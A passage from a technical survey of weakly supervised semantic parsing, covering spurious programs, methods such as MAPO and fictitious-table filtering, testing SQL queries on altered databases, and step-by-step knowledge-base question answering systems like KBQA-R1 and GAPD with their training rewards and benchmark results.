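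Liang and colleagues divide the remaining errors into search failures, where training never found a program with a high reward, and ranking failures, where a good program was in the beam but the network ranked another higher. They put search failures at 10% of questions or more, because even the best programs found had an average F1 of only 89.5. They put ranking failures at about 20%, from the gap between 89.5 and 67.2. Both estimates come from differences between average scores, so they only roughly measure the number of questions affected. By exact match, the search found a completely correct answer for 79.8% of questions, though incomplete official answers must account for some of the misses. The estimate also counts finding a spurious program as a successful search. They attribute the ranking failures largely to overfitting and spurious programs, but do not say how many come from each.

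### A buffer of good programs

The reserved 0.1 has a cost. It goes to a program that the search chose for its reward alone, and if that program is spurious, the network keeps practising it. Much the same team addressed this in a later system, MAPO, which Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, describe. MAPO keeps a buffer of all the rewarded programs it has found for each question. If *w* is the total probability that the network currently gives to the programs in the buffer, the expected reward for a question splits into two parts:

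expected reward = *w* × (average reward inside the buffer) + (1 − *w*) × (average reward outside it).

This is the same quantity that REINFORCE maximises, written so that a computer can go through a small buffer, calculate the inside part exactly, and use random samples only for the rest.

Counting the buffered programs exactly makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose every program has a reward of either 1 or 0, the buffer holds rewarded programs with a total probability of 0.3, and rewarded programs not yet found have a total probability of 0.1. If we draw one program from the whole set, the reward is 1 with probability 0.4, and its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If we instead count the 0.3 exactly and draw only from the remaining 0.7, the drawn program has a 1/7 chance of being rewarded and adds 0.7 to the estimate when it is. The average is still 0.4, but the variance falls to 0.7² × 1/7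 × 6/7 = 0.06. The gradient benefits in the same way, so each training step depends less on which programs happened to be drawn.

Early in training *w* is close to zero, so the buffered programs would have almost no effect. MAPO therefore uses a fixed minimum whenever *w* falls below it. This distorts the objective at first, but the distortion fades as the network gives the buffered programs more probability. MAPO also records which program beginnings it has explored completely, so that it never explores the same program twice. Removing either the minimum or this record left accuracy on the development questions below 10%, no better than REINFORCE.

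The team tested MAPO on two sets of questions about Wikipedia tables, using the Neural Symbolic Machine's architecture with more functions. WikiTableQuestions, the source of the question about Greece's last Summer Olympics, has 18,496 questions that often need comparison or arithmetic. WikiSQL has 80,654 simpler ones. With ten networks combined, MAPO scored 46.3% on WikiTableQuestions and 74.9% on WikiSQL. A single network scored 43.8% and 72.6%. The previous best on WikiTableQuestions was 43.7%, so nearly all of the reported 2.6-point gain came from combining networks. The WikiSQL result is more impressive because it beats several systems trained on correct programs, although the best of those reached 78.5%.

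MAPO weights each program in its buffer by the probability the network gives it. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes MAPO less prone to spurious programs than training equally on every program that earned the reward. Their example of a spurious program is one that computes 2 + 2 to answer "what is two times two". On the development questions of WikiTableQuestions, MAPO scored 42.3% and iterative maximum likelihood 36.8%. But the network can still give a spurious program a higher probability than a correct one.

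### More than a thousand ways to be right by accident

In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) measured how common spurious programs are. Their system reads instructions about a small simulated world, rather than questions about a knowledge base, and writes programs that change the world accordingly. As in question answering, it learns only from the correct result. One instruction is that a man with a yellow hat should go and stand to the left of a woman dressed in blue. The correct program finds the person with the yellow hat and moves him to the left of the person in the blue shirt. A spurious program moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1, which happens to produce the same scene.

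On average, at least 1,600 programs per training example reached the correct final state, and almost all of them didn't match what the instructions meant. There are so many because a program can pick out a person by shirt, hat or position, and these options multiply over several moves. For questions about tables, Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, found about 25,000 programs per question that returned the right answer. In a sample of 252 questions for which they had a correct program, about 3,000 programs on average behaved the same way as the correct one, so the great majority of the 25,000 were probably spurious.

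Nobody seems to have counted spurious programs for the Neural Symbolic Machine. There are probably far fewer, since it has only four functions and most of its programs are only one or two expressions long.

Many spurious programs are also short, and a network that chooses each token at random is much more likely to complete a short program than a long one. In Guu and colleagues' example, the short spurious program starts out about a hundred times as probable as the correct one. Because the search concentrates on programs to which the network already assigns high probability, it may never reach the correct one.

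### How training entrenches a wrong program

Even if the search finds both programs, the usual training rules favour the wrong one. Suppose a spurious program has a probability of 0.10 and the correct one 0.001. Both earn a reward of 1, and all other programs earn nothing. Guu and colleagues compare the weight that each rule gives to the push towards a program:

- Reinforcement learning uses the program's probability, so the weights are 0.10 and 0.001.
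- Marginal likelihood maximises the logarithm of the total probability of getting the right answer. Its weights are the same probabilities divided by their sum, 0.101, which gives 0.990 and 0.0099.
- The "meritocratic" update raises the marginal-likelihood weights to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. With β = 1 nothing changes. With β = 0 both programs get 0.5.

We can simplify one training step by assuming that each program has its own adjustable score and that a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A step of size 1 then adds a program's weight to its score and subtracts its probability times the sum of the weights. The odds in favour of the spurious program start at 100 to 1.

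| Rule | Weight on the spurious program | Weight on the correct program | Odds after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.001 | 109 to 1 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 241 to 1 |
| Meritocratic, β = 0.25 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 152 to 1 |
| Meritocratic, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 91 to 1 |

Only the last rule narrows the gap. For a single question, marginal likelihood and reinforcement learning update the model in the same direction, and marginal likelihood looks worse here only because its update is ten times as large. Its advantage appears across questions, because it gives every question a total weight of 1, while reinforcement learning gives almost no weight to a question whose rewarded programs are all improbable.

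The meritocratic update keeps the correct program probable enough for training on other examples to favor it, but it can't identify that program from this question alone. If training continued on only this question with β = 0, each program would end with half the probability. Guu and colleagues point out that correct programs for sentences about a yellow hat will all contain the same piece of code, while the spurious ones follow no consistent pattern, so their effects tend to cancel out. That argument is weaker when the mistake is consistent. Most people are citizens of the country they were born in, so a program that looks up country of birth will earn the reward on most questions about citizenship, and training on other examples will mostly reinforce the error.

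Guu and colleagues randomised the beam search to help it find correct programs. Each time the search fills a place in its list, it picks a random continuation with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the most probable one. They tested this on three kinds of world, where the system had to mix liquids (Alchemy), rearrange shapes (Tangrams) or move people (Scene). The table gives accuracy after five instructions, with a beam size of 32.

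| Search | Weights | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | Marginal likelihood | 23.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Randomised, ε = 0.15 | Marginal likelihood | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Randomised, ε = 0.15 | Meritocratic, β = 0 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Randomising the search helped a lot in every world. The meritocratic update raised accuracy by 9 points on Scene but lowered it by 11 on Tangrams, where a program can refer to an object only by its position, so there are fewer ways to be right by accident. With both techniques, and with settings tuned for each world, the full system reached 52.9%, 37.1% and 46.2%, compared with 47.3%, 32.2% and 32.5% for standard training with marginal likelihood.

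In one training example from Scene, the instruction describes a man in a purple shirt and red hat who moves to the right of another man. The network trained with ordinary beam search gave a probability of 0.887 to a program that moves the second person in the row to position 2, regardless of clothing. This network had a higher expected reward on the example than the network trained with the new method, which spread its probability over several programs, including correct ones. On new examples, the conventionally trained network referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat. The reward did not reveal this, but anyone who read a few of the programs would have noticed it.

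### Making up data to expose spurious programs

A spurious program depends on a coincidence in the data, so different data should expose it. Pasupat and Liang built a method on this idea. One of their tables lists an athlete's results, the last two of them in relays:

| Venue | Year | Time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2001 | 47.12 | 2nd |
| Finland | 2003 | 46.69 | 1st |
| Germany | 2005 | 46.62 | 11th |
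| Thailand | 2007 | 182.05 | 1st |
| China | 2008 | 180.32 | 7th |

The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and the answer is Thailand. A program that takes the first-place finish with the largest time also returns Thailand, as does one that subtracts 1 from the year in the last row and looks up the venue for 2007. Pasupat and Liang made fictitious versions of the table by reshuffling or resampling the entries in each column, and ran all the programs again:

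| Program | Real table | Fictitious table 1 | Fictitious table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last first-place finish | Thailand | China | Finland |
| First-place finish with the largest time | Thailand | Germany | China |
| Year before the one in the last row | Thailand | China | China |

The program that subtracts a year gives the right answer on one fictitious table by luck and a wrong answer on the next. Pasupat and Liang made 30 such tables per question and grouped programs that gave the same results on all of them, which left an average of 1,237 groups per question. They chose the five tables whose answers would eliminate the most groups on average, so that people had to answer each question only five more times.

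When the answers on these tables came from a correct program the researchers had written, they ruled out 98.7% of the spurious classes. For about a third of the questions, only one class was left. Crowd workers' answers were less reliable. They eliminated every candidate for 11.3% of the questions and removed the correct class for 9%. For the rest, they excluded 92.1% of the spurious programs. If a program could disagree with the crowd on one table and still survive, total losses fell to 3%, but the share of spurious programs excluded fell to 78%.

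Some datasets already include the extra data. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2018) deals with true-or-false statements about pictures of coloured shapes. A random program is right half the time, so spurious programs are common. But each statement comes with four pictures, and a random program is right on all four only one time in 16. Training still worked only after Goldman and colleagues had grouped statements that differ only in details such as colour, shape or number, and written programs by hand for 106 of the resulting patterns.

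### Comparing related questions and rival programs

*Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, by Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), uses the same pictures but compares statements with each other. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share a phrase, so their programs should share a piece of code. Gupta and colleagues gave an extra reward to programs that represent a shared phrase in the same way. They also redesigned the programming language, because the old one had shortcuts that led to different code for the same phrase in different sentences.

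On the public test set, the share of statements that the system judged correctly on all four pictures rose from 61.3% to 69.6% with the new language alone. Adding the extra reward raised it to 71.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the new language, in which a phrase always means the same thing. This presumably also makes the programs easier for an auditor to read.

Cheng and Lapata (2018), in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, tried to reconstruct Freebase questions from their programs. "Where did she die?" is hard to recover from a program that looks up a place of birth, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the program is spurious. Spurious paths are still a problem on knowledge graphs. *Reward on Path* (2026) describes a question about a newspaper's language that also specifies where the newspaper circulates. An earlier scoring method gave the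 highest rank to a path that reaches the correct language without checking the region. A reward trained to score whole paths ranked the path that matched the official query above that one.

*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) describes a way to filter out spurious programs by majority vote. The method runs all the candidate programs for a question on data from other training examples, takes the majority result in each case, and discards programs that disagree with the majority too often. No one has to supply answers for these runs. In a check by hand on 30 statements about pictures, discarding every program that ever disagreed with the majority removed 82% of the spurious programs, and over 99% of the programs removed were spurious. But this strict rule made the trained system worse, possibly because it also discarded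 good programs early in training. With a more lenient rule, the share of statements judged correctly on all four pictures rose from 74.0% to 75.2%, and accuracy on WikiTableQuestions rose from 44.4% to 44.8%.

Voting works even when most candidates are spurious, as long as the spurious programs are wrong in different ways. This condition failed for "There are 2 black blocks". The majority agreed with a program that checks for at least two black blocks, so the filter discarded the programs that check for exactly two.

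### Testing a finished program on altered data

So an auditor can't treat a correct answer as proof that the program was correct. The two were almost unrelated in *GeoScope* (2026), a system that answers questions about satellite images by writing and running programs. Its developers judged 60 of its counting programs without looking at the answers, and found that only 27 expressed everything in the question. A typical fault was to reduce "the parking lot in the lower right" to "the lower right". The system answered correctly 41% of the time when the program was acceptable and 42% of the time when it was faulty. Replacing the generated programs with hand-written ones hardly changed the accuracy, which suggests that most of the wrong answers had another cause.

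The auditor does have the program, though, and can read it or run it on other data. An auditor who suspects that a system answers "Where did she die?" by looking up the place of birth can copy the knowledge base, change her place of death and run the program again. If the program doesn't return the new place, it is wrong. The auditor knows what the answer should be because they made the change. Reading a one-hop program is quicker than testing it, but the test also works on long queries, where a reader would easily miss a mistake.

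Researchers now apply such tests to systems that write SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The usual benchmark runs the generated query and a human-written reference query on one database and compares the results. In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) instead searched for a small database on which the two queries give different results. They used a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. They tested ten leading systems on the 1,533 development questions of the BIRD benchmark. The top system's accuracy fell from 71.32% to 57.82%, because 207 of its queries had agreed with the reference only on the benchmark's own data. Finding such a database took less than four seconds on average.

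Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of these disagreements by hand. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in most of the rest. One reference query was meant to find patients with an abnormal protein level, but a misplaced "OR" made half of its condition meaningless. It still returned the right date of birth on the benchmark's database, so this human-written query was also a spurious program. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 generated queries were wrong, or one in twenty of those that had passed the original test. Because only 50 cases were checked, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 80.

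In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) had language models invent the test databases from the question and the structure of the original database. When a query had to match the reference on both the original and the invented data, accuracy fell by 3 to 14 points across ten systems. GPT 5.4 dropped from 40% to about 26% on 135 difficult questions from the Spider 2.0 benchmark. Some of this drop may again come from faulty reference queries, because the same reference queries still determine the correct answers on the invented data.

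Both methods need a reference query. Benchmarks supply one, but for a user's new question the auditor has to either make changes with a known effect, as with the place of death, or ask a person to answer the question again on altered data. Passing these checks does not prove a program correct. *SpotIt* searched only databases with at most five rows per table, and the program that subtracts a year from the last row passed on one fictitious table before it failed on another.

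## Language models that query a knowledge base step by step

KB-BINDER (2023) gives a large language model a few example questions with their programs, has it draft a program for a new question, and then matches the names in the draft to items in the knowledge base. ChatKBQA (2024) fine-tunes the model first and also corrects the draft afterwards. *KBQA-R1* (2026) classes both as end-to-end methods, because the model writes the whole program before any of it runs. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 return to the Neural Symbolic Machine's method, in which the network writes one step, the software runs it, and the next step can use the result.

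### One invented name in a whole query

Most of these systems end up with a query in SPARQL, the standard language for querying triples. A typical SPARQL query lists several conditions, and a result has to meet all of them. *KBQA-o1* (Luo, E and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes film.actor when the question needs the relation film.actor.film. No triple has film.actor as its relation, so nothing meets that condition and the whole query returns an empty list. The database gives no error message because the query is still valid SPARQL. A correct query about a fact that the knowledge base lacks also returns an empty list.

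Language models make this mistake easily because relation names are partly arbitrary. Someone asking which character is in a story could not guess that Freebase calls the link book.book_character.appears_in_stories. Fine-tuning teaches the model the names in the training questions, but Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, point out that models which write the program in one pass struggle when the program needs a relation that was not in training. The Neural Symbolic Machine could not produce a nonexistent relation, because its interpreter offered only relations that connected the current entities to something in the knowledge base.

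*KBQA-R1* reports that when its system has to write all its steps at once, F1 falls from 83.4 to 63.2 on WebQSP and from 86.1 to 49.8 on GrailQA, a benchmark of 64,331 Freebase questions. This comparison puts one-shot methods at a disadvantage because the system was designed for several turns. TIARA, an older parser, reached an F1 of 81.9 on GrailQA without working in several turns. It retrieves likely entities and relations before it writes the program, and it restricts what the model can write.

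### Think, act, read the result

In the newer systems, the language model writes a little reasoning and then an action. Conventional software runs the action and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model answers. This pattern is called ReAct, for reasoning and acting. Four systems use it on Freebase in slightly different ways. The latest, *GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), keeps KBQA-R1's loop and changes its training.

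| System | What the model writes | What it reads back | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBQA-o1 (January 2025) | One of eight functions | The function it has just added | The finished program, which the software runs |
| KnowCoder-A1 (October 2025) | Searches and SPARQL queries | Results and error messages | The model types it |
| KBQA-R1 (2026) | Six kinds of action | The entities found so far | The model types it |
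| GAPD (May 2026) | The same six | The same | The model types it |

KBQA-o1 does not show the model which entities a step returns. It compensates with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations, scores each finished program with a second language model, and returns to the promising branches. This is slow. *KBQA-R1* reports 28.8 model calls per question for KBQA-o1 on WebQSP and 2.65 for its own system. It also describes KBQA-o1's search as "flying blind", and gives an example in which KBQA-o1 built one expression, started another, finished on the wrong one and returned nothing. KBQA-o1 does look up which relations connect to the program so far, so "blind" is an exaggeration, but a model that had seen the empty result could have tried something else.

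In an example from *KnowCoder-A1*, a model uses the result of one query to correct the next. The model was asked which of the colleges Charles Drew attended has the latest founding date. Its first query returned Dunbar High School. The model wrote that the question was about a college, searched for the type "College/University", added it as a condition and got the McGill University Faculty of Medicine. The Neural Symbolic Machine used a similar filter for a question about Russell Wilson's college, but its network never saw the names of the schools, so it had to predict that a filter would be needed.

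### Six actions and one question with two hops

KBQA-R1's actions build a program in a bracketed notation much like the Neural Symbolic Machine's Lisp. After each turn, the software translates the program so far into SPARQL and runs it.

| Action | Arguments | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Find_relation | An entity or saved set, and a relation | Everything that the relation links to it |
| Merge | Two sets, or a set and a type | The entities in both sets, or the members of that type |
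| Order | MAX or MIN, a set and a relation | The members with the largest or smallest value |
| Compare | "Less than", "at most", "more than" or "at least", a relation and a number | Every entity whose value passes the comparison |
| Time_constraint | A relation and a time | The members of the current set for which the relation gives that time |
| Count | A set | The number of members |

Find_relation replaces Hop, and Order replaces ArgMax and ArgMin. Filtering now takes two actions. Find_relation collects everything with the required property, and Merge keeps only the items that are also in the set being filtered. Compare, Time_constraint and Count are new.

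*KBQA-R1* includes a full trace for a GrailQA question about which other short stories share a character with *Doing Clarence a Bit of Good*. Answering it takes two hops through a real bridge entity, the character Reggie Pepper.

| Turn | What the model wrote | What the software ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find_relation from *Doing Clarence a Bit of Good* along book.book_character.character_appearing | The same hop along book.book_character.appears_in_stories | Reggie Pepper |
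| 2 | Find_relation from Reggie Pepper along book.short_story.characters | As written | Seven stories, including *Doing Clarence a Bit of Good* |
| 3 | Merge with the type book.short_story | As written | The same seven |
| 4 | An answer with six stories | Nothing | |

The program that ran at turn 3, with Reggie Pepper's Freebase identifier in it, is:

```
(AND (JOIN book.short_story.characters m.0dzx0p)
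     book.short_story)
```

In SPARQL, without the prefixes, this amounts to:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?x WHERE {
  ?x book.short_story.characters m.0dzx0p .
  ?x type.object.type book.short_story .
}
```

The answer is correct, but this query retrieves short stories with Reggie Pepper in them without referring to the story that the question starts from. After his name appeared at the end of turn 1, the model copied his identifier into turn 2 instead of using the saved result, expression1. If an editor later added a second character to *Doing Clarence a Bit of Good*, the final query would miss that character's other stories. An auditor therefore needs the whole trace, not just the last query. The same problem appears in one of the traces that Sun and colleagues print, where the model copies an identifier and the correct program uses the saved set.

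The query also returns seven stories, but the model's answer has six. The model dropped *Doing Clarence a Bit of Good* because the question asks for other stories. None of the six actions can remove an item from a set, so the model had to write a shorter list. The trace records this decision in the reasoning text and in the difference between the two lists, but no executed step produced the final answer.

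### What the loop keeps and what it gives up

KBQA-R1 keeps much of the Neural Symbolic Machine's design. The neural network writes short steps, conventional software runs each one exactly, and each result gets a name. Executed steps can use only relations attached to the current entities. An auditor can still repeat every step without the neural network.

The answer is less strictly tied to the last step than in the Neural Symbolic Machine, which always returned the value of its last variable and whose network never received an entity's name. A language model receives the names, has been trained on a great deal of text about many of the entities, and writes the answer itself. It could copy an identifier wrongly, leave out an item or add one from its training data.

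Training only partly discourages this. *KnowCoder-A1* starts from example traces in which every answer appeared in an earlier result, but the reward used later in training does not check for this. Sun, Hao and colleagues describe retrieval as their system's only source of knowledge, and their reward is zero if the model never calls the search tool. But a model that searched once, ignored the result and answered from memory would still receive the full reward if its answer was right. Comparing the typed answer with the last executed result is a simple check that would immediately reveal the missing seventh story.

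### The relation that ran may not be the one the model wrote

At turn 1 the model wrote a relation that doesn't exist, character_appearing, and the software ran appears_in_stories instead. KBQA-R1 does this routinely. It compares the relation the model wrote with every relation attached to the current entity and finds the most similar one, using a learned measure of similarity. What happens next depends on the score:

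- At 0.95 or above, the software runs the closest relation.
- From 0.3 up to 0.95, it runs the closest relation but also lists other candidates, to signal that it is unsure.
- Below 0.3, it rejects the action and shows the model which relations are available.

The matching and the checks let the system handle the invented names that break one-shot queries. Without them, F1 drops from 83.4 to 64.1 on WebQSP and from 86.1 to 67.1 on GrailQA. The model also gets better at writing real names. During reinforcement learning on WebQSP, the average similarity between the relation it wrote and the closest match rose from about 0.94 to 0.98.

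A threshold of 0.3 is low, though, and relations with similar names can have different meanings. If a politician's place of death is missing from the data and the model correctly generates that relation, the software may well run place of birth instead. Code assistance in the Neural Symbolic Machine could lead to the same mistake, but its trace did not show which relation the network needed. KBQA-R1's trace contains both the relation the model generated and the one that ran. If they differ, an auditor can see that the model generated the right relation but the data did not contain it.

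A reader can detect a substituted relation this way only if the log keeps both the model's action and the program that ran. In a daylight-saving example from Sun and colleagues, the software returns a message that no relation matched and names the substitute. The Reggie Pepper trace has no such message, so a reader has to compare the action with the program. *KBQA-R1* prints that trace again in a side-by-side comparison with KBQA-o1, but with appears_in_stories already in the action line. Someone who saw only this second version would think the model had supplied the name itself.

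### Reasoning written around given actions

An untrained model rarely completes a correct series of actions, so KBQA-R1 first learns from example traces. The training questions come with correct programs, which the researchers convert into actions. At each turn, a larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B, gets the next correct action as a hint and writes reasoning that leads up to it. The researchers keep traces that reach the right answer in the right format, delete the hints, and train the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the resulting traces.

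This works well for producing training data. On GrailQA, 67.0% of the traces were usable, compared with 39.3% when the large model had no hints. Training on the traces written without hints lowered the finished system's F1 from 86.1 to 78.3.

The hints in *KBQA-R1* seem to produce justifications after the fact, although *KBQA-R1* argues that they make the model justify each action "rather than fabricating post-hoc explanations". The larger model already has the action when it writes the reasoning, even though the reasoning comes first in the text. The smaller model then learns to write similar reasoning. In use it has no hint, and its reasoning may well influence the action that follows, but the training doesn't test whether it does. Sun, Hao and colleagues produce their example traces in a similar way, by showing a large model the correct SPARQL query. The examples for *KnowCoder-A1* have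 less of this problem because Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 wrote them without seeing the correct query, and the researchers filtered them by answer.

When the reasoning and the actions disagree, an auditor should trust the actions. At turn 3 of the Reggie Pepper trace, the model wrote that it needed to keep only short stories and remove *Doing Clarence a Bit of Good*, but the Merge that followed checked the type and removed nothing.

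### Rewards within a group

After the imitation stage, KBQA-R1 learns from answers. The reward is the F1 of the typed answer, plus 0.1 for correct formatting if the F1 is above zero. The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question the model makes several attempts, five in this case, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (*r₁* + … + *rₙ*)/*n*

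The group's average plays the part that B(*x*) played in REINFORCE, so above-average attempts become more probable and below-average ones less. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and penalises drift from the version that finished the imitation stage. *KnowCoder-A1* also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here is an invented group with an average reward of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.49:

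| Attempt | F1 | Reward | Advantage | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.1 | +0.54 | +1.10 |
| B | 1 | 1.1 | +0.54 | +1.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.56 | −1.14 |
| E | 0 | 0 | −0.56 | −1.14 |

If all five attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the question, which is one reason for the imitation stage. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. With rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the last attempt's advantage is only −0.08 before division but −2 after it, so training discourages that attempt more strongly than the complete failures in the table.

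The form of the reward used in reinforcement learning can greatly affect accuracy. *KnowCoder-A1* tried a reward that a model could earn by including a single correct entity in its answer. The model learned to return long lists, and its F1 on GrailQA was 62.8, no better than before reinforcement learning. Ordinary F1 was also not ideal as a reward at the start of training, because it can give an incomplete answer and a padded one the same score. If the correct answer is {A1, A2}, then {A1} and {A1, A2, A3, A4} both have an F1 of 0.67. *KnowCoder-A1* therefore began with a version that gives more weight to precision, which scores the short answer 0.83 and the padded one 0.56, and switched to ordinary F1 later. The model trained this way reached an F1 of 80.5 on GrailQA.

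### Finding the step that failed

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a model takes two correct steps and then follows the wrong relation, training discourages all three steps equally. GAPD (gold-action policy distillation) uses the correct programs to separate them:

1. The software runs the correct actions for a training question and records the set of entities after each one.
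2. It does the same for the model's own attempt, and looks for a point where the two sets agree. Agreement means that the number of entities in both sets, divided by the number in either, is at least 0.95.
3. It adds the next correct action to the prompt and has the same model calculate how probable each token of the original attempt would have been with this hint.
4. Tokens that the hint makes less probable get an extra penalty, and tokens that it makes more probable get a bonus.

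The adjustment for a token is the logarithm of its probability with the hint minus the logarithm without it. Sun and colleagues limit this to between −2 and 2, halve it and add it to the GRPO advantage. For example, the failed attempt D has an advantage of −0.56. If a token in the wrong relation had a probability of 0.4 without the hint and 0.04 with it, the difference in logarithms is −2.3, which is limited to −2. Adding half of that to −0.56 gives the token an advantage of −1.56. A token that goes from 0.5 to 0.7 with the hint ends up at −0.39. The whole attempt still counts as a failure, but the token in the wrong relation is penalized four times as much as the other token.

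The model's steps must be matched to the correct actions by entity, because the model may take them in a different order from the correct program. Pairing them by position instead gave an F1 of 81.2 on GrailQA, compared with 86.1 for training on answers alone and 89.5 for matching by entity. Guiding only the first turn gave 87.9, about half of the gain over training on answers alone. The extra scoring makes training take about one and a half times as long, but adds no computation when the model answers questions.

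*KnowCoder-A1* reports the opposite result from supervising intermediate steps. F1 on GrailQA fell from 80.5 to 73.0 when training subtracted 0.2 from the reward each time the model used a relation it had not seen in an earlier result or wrote a query that timed out. The paper suggests that such penalties discourage attempts that make a mistake and then recover. The two findings are probably compatible, because these penalties lowered the reward for the whole attempt without showing the model a better step, while GAPD picks out individual tokens and compares them with a correct action.

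GAPD scores the reasoning as well as the actions, so training pushes the model toward the words it would have written if it had been given the correct next action. This is another reason to treat the reasoning as weak evidence.

### Do spurious programs come back?

A reward based only on the answer cannot distinguish a correct program from a spurious one, which reaches the right answer by accident. *KnowCoder-A1* includes what looks like an example, though it presents the case as robust reasoning. The question is "who plays london tipton in suite life on deck?" The model first queried for the actor who played that character in that show and got no result, probably because it used Freebase's film relations and the show is a television series. A second attempt, through award nominations, also failed. The model then dropped the show from the query, searched for who had played London Tipton in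 any film, and got Brenda Song, the right answer.

That query returns the right answer only because the same actress played the character throughout. If the producers had recast the role, it could have returned the wrong person. The loop may encourage this shortcut. When a condition leads to an empty result, the easiest way to get an answer is to remove the condition, and the model receives the full reward if that answer happens to be right.

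The reported scores can't show how common this is. *KnowCoder-A1* does not report the accuracy of its programs, on the grounds that the method isn't fully based on semantic parsing. *KBQA-R1* and Sun and colleagues both report exact match, but define it as returning exactly the right set of answers. GrailQA's original exact-match score compared programs, so figures for older systems in the same column may measure something stricter. All these benchmarks come with correct programs, so researchers could compare the generated programs with the correct ones, or run both on altered data.

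GAPD deals with part of the problem. When asked "what island is larger than 0.25 in maximum length?", the model chose "at least" instead of "more than", and GAPD gave that token the largest penalty. The two comparisons give different answers only if some island is exactly 0.25 long, so a reward based on answers would often fail to penalize the mistake.

But GAPD does not correct a step that reaches the same entities as the correct step. Sun and colleagues designed it this way so that the model remains free to find equivalent routes. As a result, a model that looks up a person's place of birth to find out where they died gets no correction if the two places are the same.

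### Results in 2026

GrailQA divides its questions by how much they differ from the training data. The i.i.d. questions resemble the training questions, the compositional ones combine familiar relations in new ways, and the zero-shot ones use relations that never appeared in training. Each cell gives F1, then exact match on answers.

| System | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
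| GAPD | 93.8 / 92.8 | 87.0 / 82.4 | 88.7 / 87.8 | 89.5 / 87.8 |
| KBQA-R1 | 91.5 / 90.0 | 82.5 / 78.0 | 85.2 / 83.6 | 86.1 / 83.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 68.6 / 62.0 | 68.8 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 79.1 | 76.3 / 72.0 |
| gpt-5.3-codex | 64.3 / 55.6 | 65.6 / 56.2 | 79.6 / 77.4 | 73.5 / 68.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.1 / 64.0 | 65.7 / 57.1 | 78.0 / 73.9 | 73.9 / 68.5 |
| GLM-5 | 62.1 / 46.0 | 64.4 / 51.4 | 75.5 / 68.7 | 70.2 / 60.0 |

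Sun and colleagues published these figures in May 2026. GAPD and KBQA-R1 are both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, trained for this task and tested on GrailQA's development questions. The other four are general-purpose models that used KBQA-R1's actions without being trained on them. Because of the cost, the researchers tested these four on only 500 questions from three benchmarks, 200 of them from GrailQA. With 200 questions, Claude's exact match score of 72.0 could be off by about six points either way. Judging by the percentages, only about 50 of the 200 questions were i.i.d. and 35 compositional, so the scores in those columns are even less precise.

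GAPD leads Claude in F1 by 25 points on i.i.d. questions but only 7 on zero-shot ones, so much of its advantage seems to come from familiarity with this benchmark's relations and phrasing. The general-purpose models come closer on GraphQuestions, a benchmark with long multi-hop questions, where Kimi-K2.5 has an F1 of 53.3 and GAPD 55.1. All four general-purpose models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the table is a poor guide to what a current model would score.

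The action set also helps models that were not trained on it. *KBQA-R1* ran the four general-purpose models with plain SPARQL on the same 500 questions. Switching to the six actions, with their feedback, raised average F1 by 11 to 18 points. Claude's score rose from 55.1 to 71.6, while KBQA-R1 scored 79.0 with about half as many turns.

The trained systems' scores need to be compared with some care. Luo and colleagues report an F1 of 78.5 on GrailQA for KBQA-o1, using only 40 labelled questions plus unlabelled ones, while KBQA-R1's imitation stage used more than 29,000 traces built from correct programs. KnowCoder-A1's score of 80.5 was measured on a sample of 600 questions.

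On WebQSP, GAPD reaches an F1 of 86.1, compared with 69.0 for the Neural Symbolic Machine in 2017. Programs have improved less than this gap suggests. The newer systems receive the question's entities already linked to Freebase, while the Neural Symbolic Machine relied on an imperfect linker. GAPD also trains on correct programs, whereas the Neural Symbolic Machine trained only on answers. STAGG trained on full queries is a fairer comparison in terms of training data. It scored 71.7 in 2016, but it also had to do its own linking.

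WebQSP's official answers also limit what a high score can show, because Zhang and colleagues judged only about half of their sample correct. A system that queries the same frozen copy of Freebase will reproduce many of the outdated answers and get credit for them. *KBQA-R1* reports that its system's top answer was correct on 88.2% of WebQSP questions with Freebase, but only 77.3% after a switch to Wikidata. The drop may come partly from Wikidata's different relations and partly from newer facts that disagree with the official answers.

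## Hidden, written and executed reasoning steps compared

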